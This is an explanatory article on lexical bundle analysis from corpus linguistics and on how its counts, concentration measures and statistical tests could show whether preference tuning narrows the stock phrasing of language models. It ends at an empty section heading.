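# Measuring how preference tuning narrows model language with lexical bundle analysis

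## What are lexical bundles, and what is preference tuning?

Lexical bundles are sequences of words, such as "on the other hand" or "I don't know if", that recur in texts by many different people. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, count them to describe how varieties of a language, such as news, fiction and conversation, differ. Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that judges prefer. Both subjects are relevant to a common complaint about chatbots, that they repeat the same few phrases.

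One such phrase is "a testament to the". In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave language models the first 500 words of each sample in BE21, a corpus of 500 samples of recent British English, and collected their continuations. The phrase never occurs in BE21, but it occurs about 163 times per million words in the machine-written English, mostly in the output of instruct models, the released assistants that have gone through further training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, produce it rarely or never. Its absence from BE21 could be chance, since people do write the phrase now and then and the corpus has only about a million words. But chance does not explain why instruct models use it more than base models, or why this is true of instruct models from different companies.

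### Counting what recurs

Bengt Altenberg used the method in the 1990s, before it had its current name, to search the London-Lund Corpus of spoken English for recurrent combinations of words. Chen and Baker (2010), in *Lexical Bundles in L1 and L2 Academic Writing*, report his estimate that 80% of the words in the corpus belonged to such a combination. Douglas Biber and four co-authors took up the approach and introduced the term "lexical bundle" in the *Longman Grammar of Spoken and Written English* (1999), a reference grammar built on a large corpus. Conrad and Biber (2005), in *The frequency and use of lexical bundles in conversation and academic prose*, credit Altenberg with the initial work. Cortes, in *Situating lexical bundles in the formulaic language spectrum*, doubts that the dozens of later bundle studies would exist if the Longman team had not replicated Altenberg's work.

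The 1999 definition of bundles, as quoted in *Comparative Analysis of Lexical Bundles in Academic Writings* (Aybek and Can, 2025), is "recurrent expressions, regardless of their idiomaticity, and regardless of their structural status". A bundle therefore need not have a special meaning or be a complete phrase. Biber, Susan Conrad and Viviana Cortes developed the idea in papers published in 2003 and 2004. The 2004 paper, *If you look at*, describes bundles as the most frequent sequences of words in a register.

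To find lexical bundles, a program moves through a text one word at a time and counts every sequence of a chosen length. From "at the end of the war", it takes the four-word sequences "at the end of", "the end of the" and "end of the war". A sequence counts as a bundle if it occurs often enough and in enough different texts. Frequency is usually measured per million words so that researchers can compare corpora of different sizes, and the minimum number of texts excludes the pet phrases of a single author. Biber and Barbieri (2007) describe this procedure in *Lexical bundles in university spoken and written registers*. They treat "don't" as one word and discard any sequence that crosses a punctuation mark.

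Both thresholds are conventions. In 1999, Biber and his co-authors required a bundle to occur ten times per million words and in at least five texts, and they limited their closer analysis to four-word bundles occurring more than 40 times per million. According to Hyland's *Bundles in Academic Discourse* (2012), later researchers chose 20 or 40 occurrences per million and required a bundle to appear in three to five texts or in a tenth of all the texts. Biber and Barbieri call their own cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers most often study four-word bundles because three-word bundles are very numerous and rather uninteresting, while five-word bundles are scarce.

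The choice of thresholds matters most in small corpora. Biber and Barbieri had only 50,400 words of talk from lecturers' office hours, where three occurrences is a rate of about 60 per million, so they required a bundle with three occurrences to appear in three different texts. Chen and Baker, with about 150,000 words in each of their corpora, required at least four occurrences, or roughly 25 per million, in at least three texts. Hyland warns that small corpora tend to yield more bundles than large ones from the same register, so a bundle count is hard to interpret without the thresholds and the corpus size.

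### Form and function

Most bundles are fragments. They begin at the edge of a phrase or clause and break off just inside the next one, as "in the case of" does. Researchers sort them by the grammar of the piece:

- Noun fragments start with a noun phrase, as in "the nature of the".
- Prepositional fragments start with a preposition, as in "as a result of".
- Verb and clause fragments contain a verb, as in "it is possible to", "what do you think" or "I don't know if".

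In the academic prose of the Longman corpus, noun fragments make up 30% of the different bundles and prepositional fragments 33%. Chen and Baker found 32.5% and 36% in a sample of published academic writing about a thirtieth of the size, with a different cut-off, so the proportions do not seem to depend on the exact threshold. They do vary with the writer, since in essays by British university students only 15.4% of the bundles were noun fragments and about half were verb and clause fragments. Academic prose also relies heavily on a few patterns. Chen and Baker report that 43 different bundles in the 2003 paper fit "the + noun + of the/a" and another 17 fit "in the + noun + of".

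Biber, Conrad and Cortes also sorted bundles by their use in discourse. Speakers use stance bundles, such as "I don't know what" and "I don't want to", to mark certainty, doubt, desire or obligation about what comes next. Discourse organisers, such as "if you look at" and "on the other hand", introduce a topic or connect it to the previous one. Referential bundles, such as "at the end of" and "the nature of the", refer to a thing, place, time or property.

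A program can find bundles, but a person has to decide what function each one serves, and that judgement can change. In 2004, Biber, Conrad and Cortes classed bundles built on "one of the" as referential. Biber and Barbieri later reclassified them as discourse organisers, because teachers mostly use them to announce a main point or sum it up.

"A testament to the" presents the same difficulty. It is clearly a noun fragment, ending in an article that belongs to the next noun phrase, but its function is harder to classify. A writer who calls a bridge a testament to the skill of its builders both describes the bridge and praises it, so the phrase could count as both a referential bundle and a stance bundle.

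### Register

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news, fiction or conversation. Biber (2009), in *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English*, considers comparing registers essential to any study of formulaic language, and his figures for conversation and academic prose support this view.

| Biber's figures | Conversation | Academic prose |
|---|---|---|
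| Common four-word sequences, with a cut-off of 10 per million words | 140 | 94 |
| Four-word bundles above 40 per million words | 44 | 19 |
| Verb or clause fragments among those above 40 | 41 | 5 |
| Bundles that form a complete phrase or clause | 15% | under 5% |
| Commonest four-word bundle, with its rate per million words | "I don't know if" (162) | "on the other hand" (101) |
| Commonest function | stance | referential |

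The two lists have little in common. People in conversation say what they know, think and want, and about half of the common bundles in conversation begin with a personal pronoun and a verb. Academic writers name things and relate them to other things. Other registers also have distinctive bundles. In a sample of the British National Corpus, Hyland found "he shook his head" and "a cup of tea" among the top bundles in fiction, and "a spokesman for the" and "in the second half" among those in news.

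Writing can be formulaic, as speech can. Biber and Barbieri compared nine university registers and found that course syllabuses and written assignments had more distinct bundles than any spoken register, including lectures. They attribute this to communicative purpose. Their clearest example comes from campus service counters, where staff complete the same few transactions all day and say "go ahead and sign that for me" to one student after another.

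As that example shows, a person with a narrow job develops narrow phrasing without any training algorithm. An assistant model also has a fairly narrow job of explaining, advising and summarising, so we should expect some repetition. A fair test therefore compares a model's output with human text of the same register. Milička and colleagues do this by having every model continue the same 500 human texts, which span many genres.

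Stock wording is also common in human writing. Hyland cites the Longman count, which found that four-word bundles occur more than 5,000 times per million words of academic prose, and three-word bundles more than 60,000 times. If none of them overlapped, four-word bundles would cover about 2% of the text and three-word bundles about 18%. Bundles in a model's answers could therefore indicate a defect if they are more frequent than in comparable human writing, or if the model relies more heavily on a few of them, but their presence alone does not.

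### Idioms and collocations

"Formulaic sequence" is the umbrella term for prefabricated wording, including bundles and idioms. The meaning of the idiom "kick the bucket" can't be worked out from its words, whereas the bundle "do you want to" means what it appears to mean. Idioms are also too rare to qualify as bundles. Biber and Barbieri put "kick the bucket" at around five occurrences per million words in fiction, one of the few registers where idioms are at all common, and found it hardly ever in real conversation. *Lexical expressions in speech and writing* (Biber, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), the reissued Longman chapter, therefore treats idiomatic phrases under a separate heading.

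Collocations are words that attract each other, typically content words. Linguists often measure the attraction with the mutual information (MI) score, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

MI = log₂ (observed count ÷ expected count)

Biber gives an example from four million words of fiction. "Old" occurs 4,233 times and "dog" 446 times, so we would expect "old dog" to occur by chance 4,233 × 446 ÷ 4,000,000 times, or about 0.47. It occurs eight times, some 17 times the expected count, which gives an MI score of 4.1. "Stray dog" occurs only twice, but its MI score is 9.1 because "stray" occurs only 34 times. Ranking by MI score instead of frequency therefore puts "stray dog" above "old dog", which matches most people's sense of which pair belongs together.

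Frequency and association scores rank longer sequences very differently. In academic prose, Biber's four-word sequence with the highest association score was "trinitro benzene sulphonic acid", which occurred ten times and scored 46.6. "In the case of" occurred 506 times but scored only 11.2, because "in", "the" and "of" are so common that they would often occur together by chance. The score also ignores word order, which is a large part of what defines a phrase. In Biber's corpus, "in" comes before 82% of the instances of "the case of", and "on" never does. He concludes that simple frequency captures such sequences better. Association scores favor technical terms, so they are less suited to testing whether a model overuses stock phrases.

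### From base model to assistant

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If it is given the opening of a news report, it continues the report. If it is given a question, it may answer or list more questions, because its training text includes both kinds of page. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually has two parts.

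Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The researchers collected prompts from hired labellers and users of OpenAI's service, and had the labellers write the desired answers. They then trained GPT-3, their base model, on these demonstrations. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example answers, which it learns to imitate.

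Next, the SFT model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model can also do the judging. Milička and colleagues note that Anthropic has used feedback that a model generates by following a list of explicit principles.

From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual rule converts the scores r of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a judge prefers A:

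P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judges' choices. Each score applies to a whole answer, and the judges' choices don't show which sentence or phrase made the answer better. The reward model can therefore learn to score a phrase highly just because it often appears in good answers.

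In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The balance between reward and penalty determines how much more probable any phrase can become. The method worked well enough to become standard. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

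Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the model on the stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or the cycle of writing and scoring. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning. SFT is not, although it is also part of post-training and all three are often loosely called "instruction tuning". SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers, with no worse answers to move away from, so the model learns phrases that are common in those examples. Preference tuning can promote a phrase that is uncommon in the examples if answers containing it tend to be preferred.

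Many studies cannot tell these two routes apart because they compare only the base model with the finished one. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measures how much eight pretrained models, eight instruction-tuned models and human speakers reuse the grammar of the preceding turn in a conversation. The tuned models reused more of it than the pretrained ones did, and the difference was larger for more frequent grammatical rules. This is good evidence that post-training changes a model's habits, but it does not show which part of post-training is responsible.

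The comparison behind "a testament to the" has the same limit, and the two kinds of model also received different prompts. The base models received only the opening of each text, while the instruct models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least five thousand words. Milička and colleagues suggest that the phrase spread across companies because developers often train on synthetic text from other models. It could spread this way during SFT alone, even if no judge ever preferred it. To separate the effects of imitation from those of preference tuning, a researcher also needs the model as it was after SFT but before preference tuning.

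## How would one measure the narrowing with lexical bundles?

If preference tuning narrows a model's language, the tuned model should rely more heavily on a few bundles than the model it started from and than people who write the same kind of text. Testing this requires text from people, the base model, the tuned model and, if its developer has released it, the SFT model. The texts have to match in register, topic and length, because a difference in any of these can change a bundle count by itself.

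### Matched continuations

One way to get such text is to cut human texts in two and have each model continue the first half. The original second half then serves as the human comparison, with the same topic, register and intended readers as the models' continuations.

Milička and colleagues did this with general English, and the samples in BE21 gave them about 1,500 words of human text for each comparison. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) used scientific English. The team took 42,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and cut each one at the sentence boundary nearest its midpoint. Base and instruct models from six families then wrote the rest, and the team compared the human, base and instruct versions, partly to calculate a score, the Triangulated Preference Shift. Both teams chose texts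 written before ChatGPT came out in 2022. More recent "human" text may contain machine phrasing, which would make the difference between human and model text look smaller than it is.

A study of narrowing in general should sample several registers equally and calculate results for each one before pooling them. Otherwise, a model that writes everything like a news report could look ordinary in a corpus that is mostly news.

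Milička and colleagues had to tell the instruct models to continue the text, because otherwise they tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it. This instruction could affect the wording. Their corpus allows a partial check because it includes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is instruction-tuned but accepts plain text as a base model does. If stock phrases are still common in that model's output, the instruction cannot be their only cause.

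Continuations probably understate the narrowing, because a model imitating an author's style may drop habits found in its ordinary answers. A second test could compare ordinary chatbot answers with human answers to the same questions, although the two sets of texts would be less closely matched.

### From raw output to a list of bundles

The first step is to clean the text. Chat models often open with a remark such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style", and sometimes they refuse to continue. If the researcher leaves these remarks in, they may be the most common bundles in the corpus. Milička and colleagues remove them from the clean version of their corpus and keep the raw version for anyone who wants to study them. Juzek and colleagues apply the same deletions to the human and machine text so that cleaning cannot create a difference between them. They use a language model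 for part of this work, with strict instructions to delete and never rephrase. That restriction is essential in a bundle study because a model that rephrased the text would add stock phrases of its own.

Next, the researcher equalises text length, because a longer text gives every bundle more chances to appear. From the same 500 openings, GPT-4 wrote about 313,000 words at one setting and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about 1.35 million at another. To control for length, Juzek and colleagues take a 50-word window from the same relative position in the human, base and instruct versions of each text, and drop all three versions if any is too short. Fifty words is enough for counting single words but contains at most 47 four-word sequences, so a bundle study would need longer windows, perhaps 1,000 words from each of 1,000 texts.

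A program then extracts every sequence of three, four and five words with no punctuation between them. Many of these sequences overlap. Chen and Baker found "it has been suggested" and "has been suggested that" six times each, always as part of "it has been suggested that". They also found "as a result of" 17 times and "a result of the" five times, and all five occurrences of "a result of the" were part of "as a result of the". Chen and Baker merged 12 such cases by hand. Aybek and Can point to a newer program, LBiaP, that identifies overlaps automatically.

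Merging is even more important with machine text, because a model may repeat whole sentences. A fixed sentence of ten words contains seven four-word sequences. If a model writes it 100 times, a count without merging adds seven bundles and 700 occurrences. Because the seven are equally common, the model's bundle use looks more varied than it is. The five most common bundles may also all be pieces of one sentence.

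Finally, the researcher sets the frequency and dispersion cut-offs. Bestgen (2018), in *Evaluating the frequency threshold for selecting lexical bundles*, tested which frequency cut-offs keep out sequences that could arise by chance. He shuffled all the words of a corpus millions of times and counted how many shuffles contained each sequence at least as often as the real text did. For four-word sequences, a cut-off of 40 per million words was high enough at every corpus size he tried, and 10 per million was high enough in corpora of 500,000 words or more. Three-word sequences needed a cut-off above 40 per million in corpora of 250,000 words or fewer.

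With a million words from each writer, a reasonable cut-off for four-word bundles would be 20 occurrences across at least five texts. Shorter and longer bundles should have their own cut-offs and be reported separately, because three-word bundles would otherwise dominate the results.

### Density and concentration

Suppose that a corpus of N words contains V different bundles, or bundle types. The commonest occurs f₁ times, the next f₂ times, and so on, and the total number of bundle occurrences is F. Bundle density is the rate of occurrences per million words:

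density = 1,000,000 × F ÷ N

The type/token ratio compares the number of different bundles with the number of occurrences:

type/token ratio = V ÷ F

A low ratio of bundle types to occurrences means that the writer reuses each bundle many times on average. The ratio depends on corpus size, because new occurrences accumulate faster than new types, so it is only comparable between corpora of the same length. It also doesn't measure how evenly the occurrences are spread over the types.

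Bundle concentration does. Its simplest measure is the share held by the k commonest bundles:

top-k share = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) ÷ F

The choice of k is arbitrary, so it helps to add a measure that uses the whole list. If pᵢ = fᵢ ÷ F is the share of bundle i, Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_V log₂ p_V)

Entropy is highest when all the bundles are equally common and falls as a few of them account for more of the occurrences. Bits are hard to picture, so an entropy of H bits can be converted to the effective number of bundles, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally common bundles that would have the same entropy. A writer with 60 equally common bundles has an effective number of 60. If one of the 60 accounts for nearly all the occurrences, the effective number is close to 1.

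An invented example shows why density is not enough. A base model and a tuned model have each written a million words.

| Invented example | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle types | 60 | 45 |
| Bundle occurrences, and so density per million words | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| Type/token ratio | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Occurrences of the top five bundles | 300 | 900 |
| Top-five share | 12.5% | 42.9% |
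| Entropy | 5.89 bits | 5.02 bits |
| Effective number of bundles | 59.4 | 32.5 |

The last two rows assume that bundles are equally common within the top five and within the rest. Any unevenness in either group would lower both figures.

A researcher who reported only density would wrongly conclude that tuning had made the language fresher, because the tuned model uses an eighth fewer bundles than the base model. But its five most frequent bundles appear three times as often as the base model's top five, and its effective number of bundles is little more than half the base model's. Readers would notice the repetition. In 300-word answers, one of the tuned model's top five bundles appears about once in every four answers, compared with about once in every 11 for the base model.

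Human writers can show the same pattern. Chen and Baker warn that one corpus may have a narrow range of bundles at very high frequencies while another has a wide range at lower frequencies. Aybek and Can compared essays by Turkish learners of English with essays by American students. They sorted the bundles by function and found that the learners used fewer bundles overall but overused a limited subset.

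A measure of vocabulary can't replace a measure of bundles, because a writer can choose unusual words and still arrange them in the same patterns. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, found that every model had a more varied vocabulary than the matching human corpus in every kind of text. Differences in length may explain part of that gap, but it remained in emails, where the lengths were similar. On a standard measure of lexical diversity, the models' emails scored from 107.3 to 149.8, while the human emails scored 101.5. Mistral Large had a middling vocabulary score but still repeated its opening phrases heavily.

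### Dispersion

Two bundles with the same frequency can be spread very differently. The simplest measure of dispersion is the proportion of texts that contain the bundle:

prevalence = texts containing the bundle ÷ all texts

Juzek and colleagues count the texts that contain a word rather than its total occurrences. They give the example of "EuroQol", the name of a health questionnaire, which a model might repeat many times in its continuations of two abstracts. The word would score two under their method, whereas its total occurrences would make it look common across the model's writing.

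Prevalence ignores repetition within a text, so a fuller measure uses the bundle's rate in each text. In notation from Sharoff, who works on frequency statistics for corpora, a bundle that occurs cᵢ times in a text of nᵢ words has a rate of fᵢ = 1,000,000 × cᵢ ÷ nᵢ in that text. With T texts, the average rate μ and the standard deviation σ are

μ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T) ÷ T

σ = √(((f₁ − μ)² + … + (f_T − μ)²) ÷ T)

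Here f stands for a bundle's rates in individual texts, not for the frequencies of different bundles as before. Dividing σ by μ gives the coefficient of variation, which is low when the bundle is evenly spread across texts. Suppose two bundles each occur 100 times in 500 texts of equal length. The first occurs once in each of 100 texts, and its coefficient is 2. The second occurs 50 times in each of two texts, and its coefficient is nearly 16. Only the first is good evidence of the model's general habits.

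### Comparing single bundles

Concentration shows how narrow the repertoire is, but a researcher will also want to know which phrases have become more frequent. The best way to find out is to make one list of bundles from all the corpora combined and count each bundle in each corpus. Otherwise a phrase that falls just below the cut-off in one corpus will appear to be missing from it.

The log ratio measures the size of a difference:

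log ratio = log₂ (rate in corpus A ÷ rate in corpus B)

Each point of log ratio represents a doubling in relative frequency. A bundle that occurs 160 times per million words in the tuned model's text and 20 times per million in the human text has a log ratio of 3, since 160 is 20 doubled three times. The formula needs rates rather than raw counts because the corpora may differ in size. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine corpus and 870 times in the human one. Those counts would give a log ratio of 1.7 if the corpora were the same size, but only 0.1 if the machine corpus were three times as large.

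The log ratio has no value when one of the counts is zero, as with "a testament to the" in BE21. The usual remedy is to add a small amount, such as half an occurrence. The phrase occurs 163 times per million words in the machine text, so adding half an occurrence gives a log ratio of about 8.3, while adding a tenth gives 10.7. For a phrase that people hardly ever use, the log ratio therefore shows that the difference is large, but its exact value depends on the amount added.

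Log-likelihood measures the strength of the evidence for a difference. If a bundle occurs a times in corpus A and b times in corpus B, the first step is to work out how many occurrences each corpus would have if the rate were the same in both:

E_A = N_A × (a + b) ÷ (N_A + N_B), and likewise for E_B

G² = 2 × (a ln(a ÷ E_A) + b ln(b ÷ E_B))

With a million words in each corpus, counts of 160 and 20 give a log-likelihood (G²) of 124. Counts of 16 and 2 have the same log ratio but a G² of 12.4. Both exceed 3.84, the threshold for a single test at the 5% level, but a researcher who tests hundreds of bundles needs a stricter threshold. The test also assumes that all occurrences are independent, which is not true of occurrences in the same text.

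Comparing model and human frequencies by ratio picks out different phrases than comparing them by difference. Juzek and colleagues subtract the human prevalence from the model's, so a word that appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones scores 0.08. This favours common words, and the top word for their instruct models is "these". They note that a ratio might be better at finding rare words that have become much more frequent. A bundle study can report both, since a small proportional rise in "on the other hand" may add more formulaic text than a huge one in a rare phrase.

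Association scores, such as the MI score, measure whether the words of a sequence belong together. In Bestgen's 4.2 million words of conversation, "so many" and "it that" both occur 348 times, but "so many" has an MI score of 5.0 and "it that" a score of −2.9. For a longer sequence, the expected count used in the MI score is the corpus size multiplied by the probability of each word.

MI favours rare words, so researchers often pair it with the t-score, which favours frequent sequences:

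t = (observed count − expected count) ÷ √(observed count)

Bestgen (2021), in *Using CollGram to Compare Formulaic Language in Human and Neural Machine Translation*, used both scores to compare human translations of 279 French newspaper articles with those of three machine translation systems. He took the scores of two-word sequences from a large reference corpus of British English. Sequences with an MI of at least 5 made up 11.2% of the human translations and 10.1% to 10.5% of the machine ones. Sequences with a t-score of at least 6 made up 58.8% of the human translations and 59.5% to 60.6% of the machine ones. The machine translations therefore had fewer distinctive combinations, as measured by MI, and more very common ones, as measured by t-score.

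### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how much the results would change with a different set of texts. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. It is important to draw whole prompts, each with its human, base and tuned continuations.

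In the Czech half of Milička and colleagues' project, treating each occurrence as independent produced an interval that was far too narrow. Gemini 1.5 Pro got stuck repeating "proti", the Czech word for "against", while writing one text. A string of "proti" therefore became one of the ten most common sequences in the machine corpus, with 1,017 occurrences. The published 95% interval for that count runs from 956 to 1,081, as if the occurrences were separate events, but they all came from that one loop. A bootstrap over prompts would leave the looping text out of some samples and include it two or three times in others. The interval would then run from zero to about 3,000, which fairly reflects how little we know about how often the model repeats "proti".

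Comparing the three continuations of the same prompt also makes the measurement more precise. Some openings lead everyone to write formulaically, and calculating the difference within each prompt cancels this out. Bestgen's translation study uses a similar design. Each article exists in four versions, so he treats the article as the unit of analysis and uses a paired test.

The bootstrap can overcount bundles, because a text drawn twice repeats every phrase in it, and a sequence from two texts can seem to come from three. The simplest solution is to fix the list of bundles before resampling, although the interval will then leave out any uncertainty about the list. Another is to draw smaller samples without replacement, so that no text appears twice.

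If a researcher picks a model's five most common bundles and measures their rates in the same text, some will have ranked in the top five partly by luck, and their rates will be too high. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the bundles from responses to half of the prompts and measuring their rates in responses to the other half.

### What can distort the count

Corpus size is the most serious problem, because rates per million words do not solve it. *Comparing lexical bundles across corpora of different sizes* (Bestgen, 2019) drew 100,000 random samples of each size from existing corpora and applied the same cut-off to all of them. With a cut-off of 20 occurrences per million words in at least three texts, a million words of British English contained 53 four-word bundles, while samples of 150,000 words from the same corpus contained 130 on average. The matching American corpus had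 fewer bundles at equal size, with 38 in the full million words and an average of 95 in the 150,000-word samples. Comparing a small American sample with the full British corpus would therefore wrongly suggest that the American corpus has more bundles.

This happens because any text has a few very common word sequences and a great many rare ones. In a corpus of 150,000 words, a sequence needs only three occurrences to reach a rate of 20 per million, and many sequences will always occur that often by chance. In a million words, it needs 20 occurrences, which few sequences reach by chance. Bestgen recommends using corpora of similar size, and he found no serious problem among corpora of at least a million words.

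This limits how finely a researcher can divide the data. The human second halves in BE21 come to about 750,000 words. Splitting them evenly over ten registers leaves 75,000 words for each, so a bundle that occurs once has a rate of 13 per million words, and one that occurs three times has a rate of 40. A study that compares registers needs much more text than one that only compares models.

Some bundles come from the prompt. If an article begins by discussing the Second World War, its continuation will probably mention it again, whether a person or a model writes it. Chen and Baker removed phrases that students had copied from their essay questions, such as "financial and non financial", as well as most bundles with proper nouns. In a continuation study, a program can ignore any sequence that already appears in the first half of the same text, in both the model's continuation and the human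 one. It should ignore the sequence only in that text, because a phrase like "on the other hand" may be repeated from the first half in one continuation but be a habit in all the others.

Repetition loops mainly affect base models, and they make tuning appear to narrow language less than it does. Milička and colleagues found that davinci-002, an old base model, tended to repeat whole sentences when it always chose the most probable token. A few texts like this can give the base model a very high top-five share. Juzek and colleagues keep one copy of the repeated text and delete the rest. Loops occur in tuned models too, so it helps to look at each model separately before pooling. In Czech, one phrase reached 346 occurrences per million words across all the models, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash used it 1,921 times per million.

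Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, directly affects how varied the output is. At temperature 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. Suppose that three phrases have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.6 these become 61%, 26% and 13%, so the most probable phrase appears more often even though the model hasn't changed. The researcher therefore has to use the same temperature for every model, even if their developers recommend different ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran all their models at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model was 1. For bundles, temperature 1 is the better starting point because it shows the probabilities that training produced. Repeating the test at a lower temperature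 would show whether the result depends on the setting.

Some software can forbid a model to write the same four-word sequence twice in one text. Juzek and colleagues used this rule to prevent loops, which is reasonable in a study of single words, but it limits every four-word bundle to one occurrence per text. The model then has to reword any phrase it would otherwise repeat, while the human writers had no such limit. If a corpus already has this restriction, one can still measure prevalence, the share of texts that contain a bundle, because the rule allows a phrase to appear once in every text. For a new corpus, it is better to generate text without the rule and remove any loops afterwards.

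Even a perfect count of fixed sequences will miss patterns with open slots, such as "not just X but Y".

### Variety within and across prompts

Output diversity can mean within-prompt variety or across-prompt variety. Within-prompt variety is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. To measure it, a researcher samples several answers to each of many prompts, compares the answers to each prompt, and averages the results. Across-prompt variety is how much a model's answers to different prompts differ. To measure it, a researcher collects one answer to each of many prompts and treats them as a single corpus. Lexical bundle analysis mostly concerns across-prompt variety.

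Sampling many answers to one prompt can miss a phrase that a model repeats across prompts. Suppose a model uses "a testament to the" in one of every 16 answers, whatever the question. Someone who draws 16 answers to one prompt will typically see the phrase once and have no reason to call it repetitive. Someone who draws one answer to each of 1,000 prompts will see it about 62 times. If the answers are 300 words long, that is about 208 occurrences per million words, more than Biber found for the most common four-word bundle in conversation. Sampling only one answer per prompt can miss repetition within a prompt. For example, 16 answers about the French Revolution may all begin with the same sentence, which the model never uses anywhere else.

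Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the Olmo 3 models' answers to the same prompt varied, using 16 answers per prompt. One of their scores counts distinct sequences of one to five words. Another uses sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to estimate how much the answers differ in content. On prompts for short stories, the first score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a fully trained model, while the second fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Some of the rise in the first score may be due to the base model repeating itself in loops at a temperature of 0.6, which would lower its score.

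They also calculate an effective number of different answers, which is much like the effective number of bundles but based on similarity of meaning. For the stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 out of a possible 16.

The trained model may still have stock phrases even though its word score rises. The score compares a story only with other stories from the same prompt, so it cannot detect a phrase that appears once in each set. Earlier research cited by Karouzos and colleagues found that RLHF reduces variety both within and across prompts, but one can fall without the other.

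The distinction also affects how to divide a fixed number of answers among prompts. A researcher collecting 16,000 answers could take 16 from each of 1,000 prompts or one from each of 16,000. Only the first plan can measure within-prompt variety, but the second is better for finding stock phrases, because answers to the same question share a topic and much of their wording, and so provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. If the researcher draws several answers to each prompt, the bootstrap should resample them together.

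## Can the method catch frames whose words change?

Lexical bundle analysis can only partly catch frames whose words change, because it counts fixed sequences and so finds a frame only where the frame's own words are adjacent. In "it's not X, it's Y", the changing words break up the frame. Under the usual rules, "it's" is one word and no sequence may cross a comma, so the longest string that every use shares is "it's not", which is too short to be a bundle. A group of three, such as "skill, patience and courage", may share only the word "and" with other groups of three, and closing lines that restate the point may share no words.

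Suppose an article praises the builders of a bridge and then ends with "It's not just a bridge, it's a testament to the skill, patience and courage of its builders." The sentence contains eight four-word sequences that don't cross a comma. Three of them, "it's not just a", "it's a testament to" and "a testament to the", could easily recur in other texts. The other five contain words that depend on the topic, such as "bridge" and "courage". A bundle count might therefore flag the opening words and the "testament" phrase, but it would miss the contrast, the list of three qualities and the repetition of earlier praise.

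### Letting one word vary

A phrase frame is a bundle with one variable word. A program finds phrase frames by taking every sequence of, say, five words, replacing one inner word with a blank, and adding together the counts of sequences that become identical. For example, "it's a testament to the", "it's a tribute to the" and "it's a monument to the" all become "it's a * to the".

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) lists the most common four-word sequences in a collection of machine-written stories, including "felt a spark of", which occurs in 3.7% of the stories, and "felt a rush of", which occurs in 3.5%. A bundle count treats these as two unrelated phrases. The frame "felt a * of" groups them with all the versions that are too rare to make the list.

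The simplest measure of how much the open slot varies is

slot variability = different fillers ÷ occurrences of the frame

A frame that occurs 100 times with ten different fillers has a variability of 0.10, whether each filler occurs ten times or one occurs 82 times and the other nine occur twice each. The effective number of fillers, calculated from entropy in the same way as the effective number of bundles, is 10 for the first frame and 2.4 for the second. The second frame is nearly a fixed phrase, so a bundle count would include it. In a corpus of a million words, the count would leave out the first frame because no single version of it reaches 20 occurrences.

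People use phrase frames too. For example, many academic bundles have the form "the + noun + of the". So this count also needs to be compared with human text of the same register.

Phrase frames are poorly suited to the contrast in the bridge sentence. If the program ignores commas, the frame "just a * it's a" matches "just a bridge, it's a". It doesn't match "just a stone bridge, it's a", because the * stands for only one word.

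A skip-gram is a series of words that occur in a given order with up to a set number of other words in between, so its gaps can vary in length. With a limit of four, "it's not … it's" matches both the bridge and the stone bridge examples. It also matches "it's not far and it's free", which isn't a correction. Skip-grams also produce far more candidates to sift. A text has one four-word sequence starting at each word, but 20 if up to three words may be skipped, and many of those will recur by chance.

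### Letting every word vary

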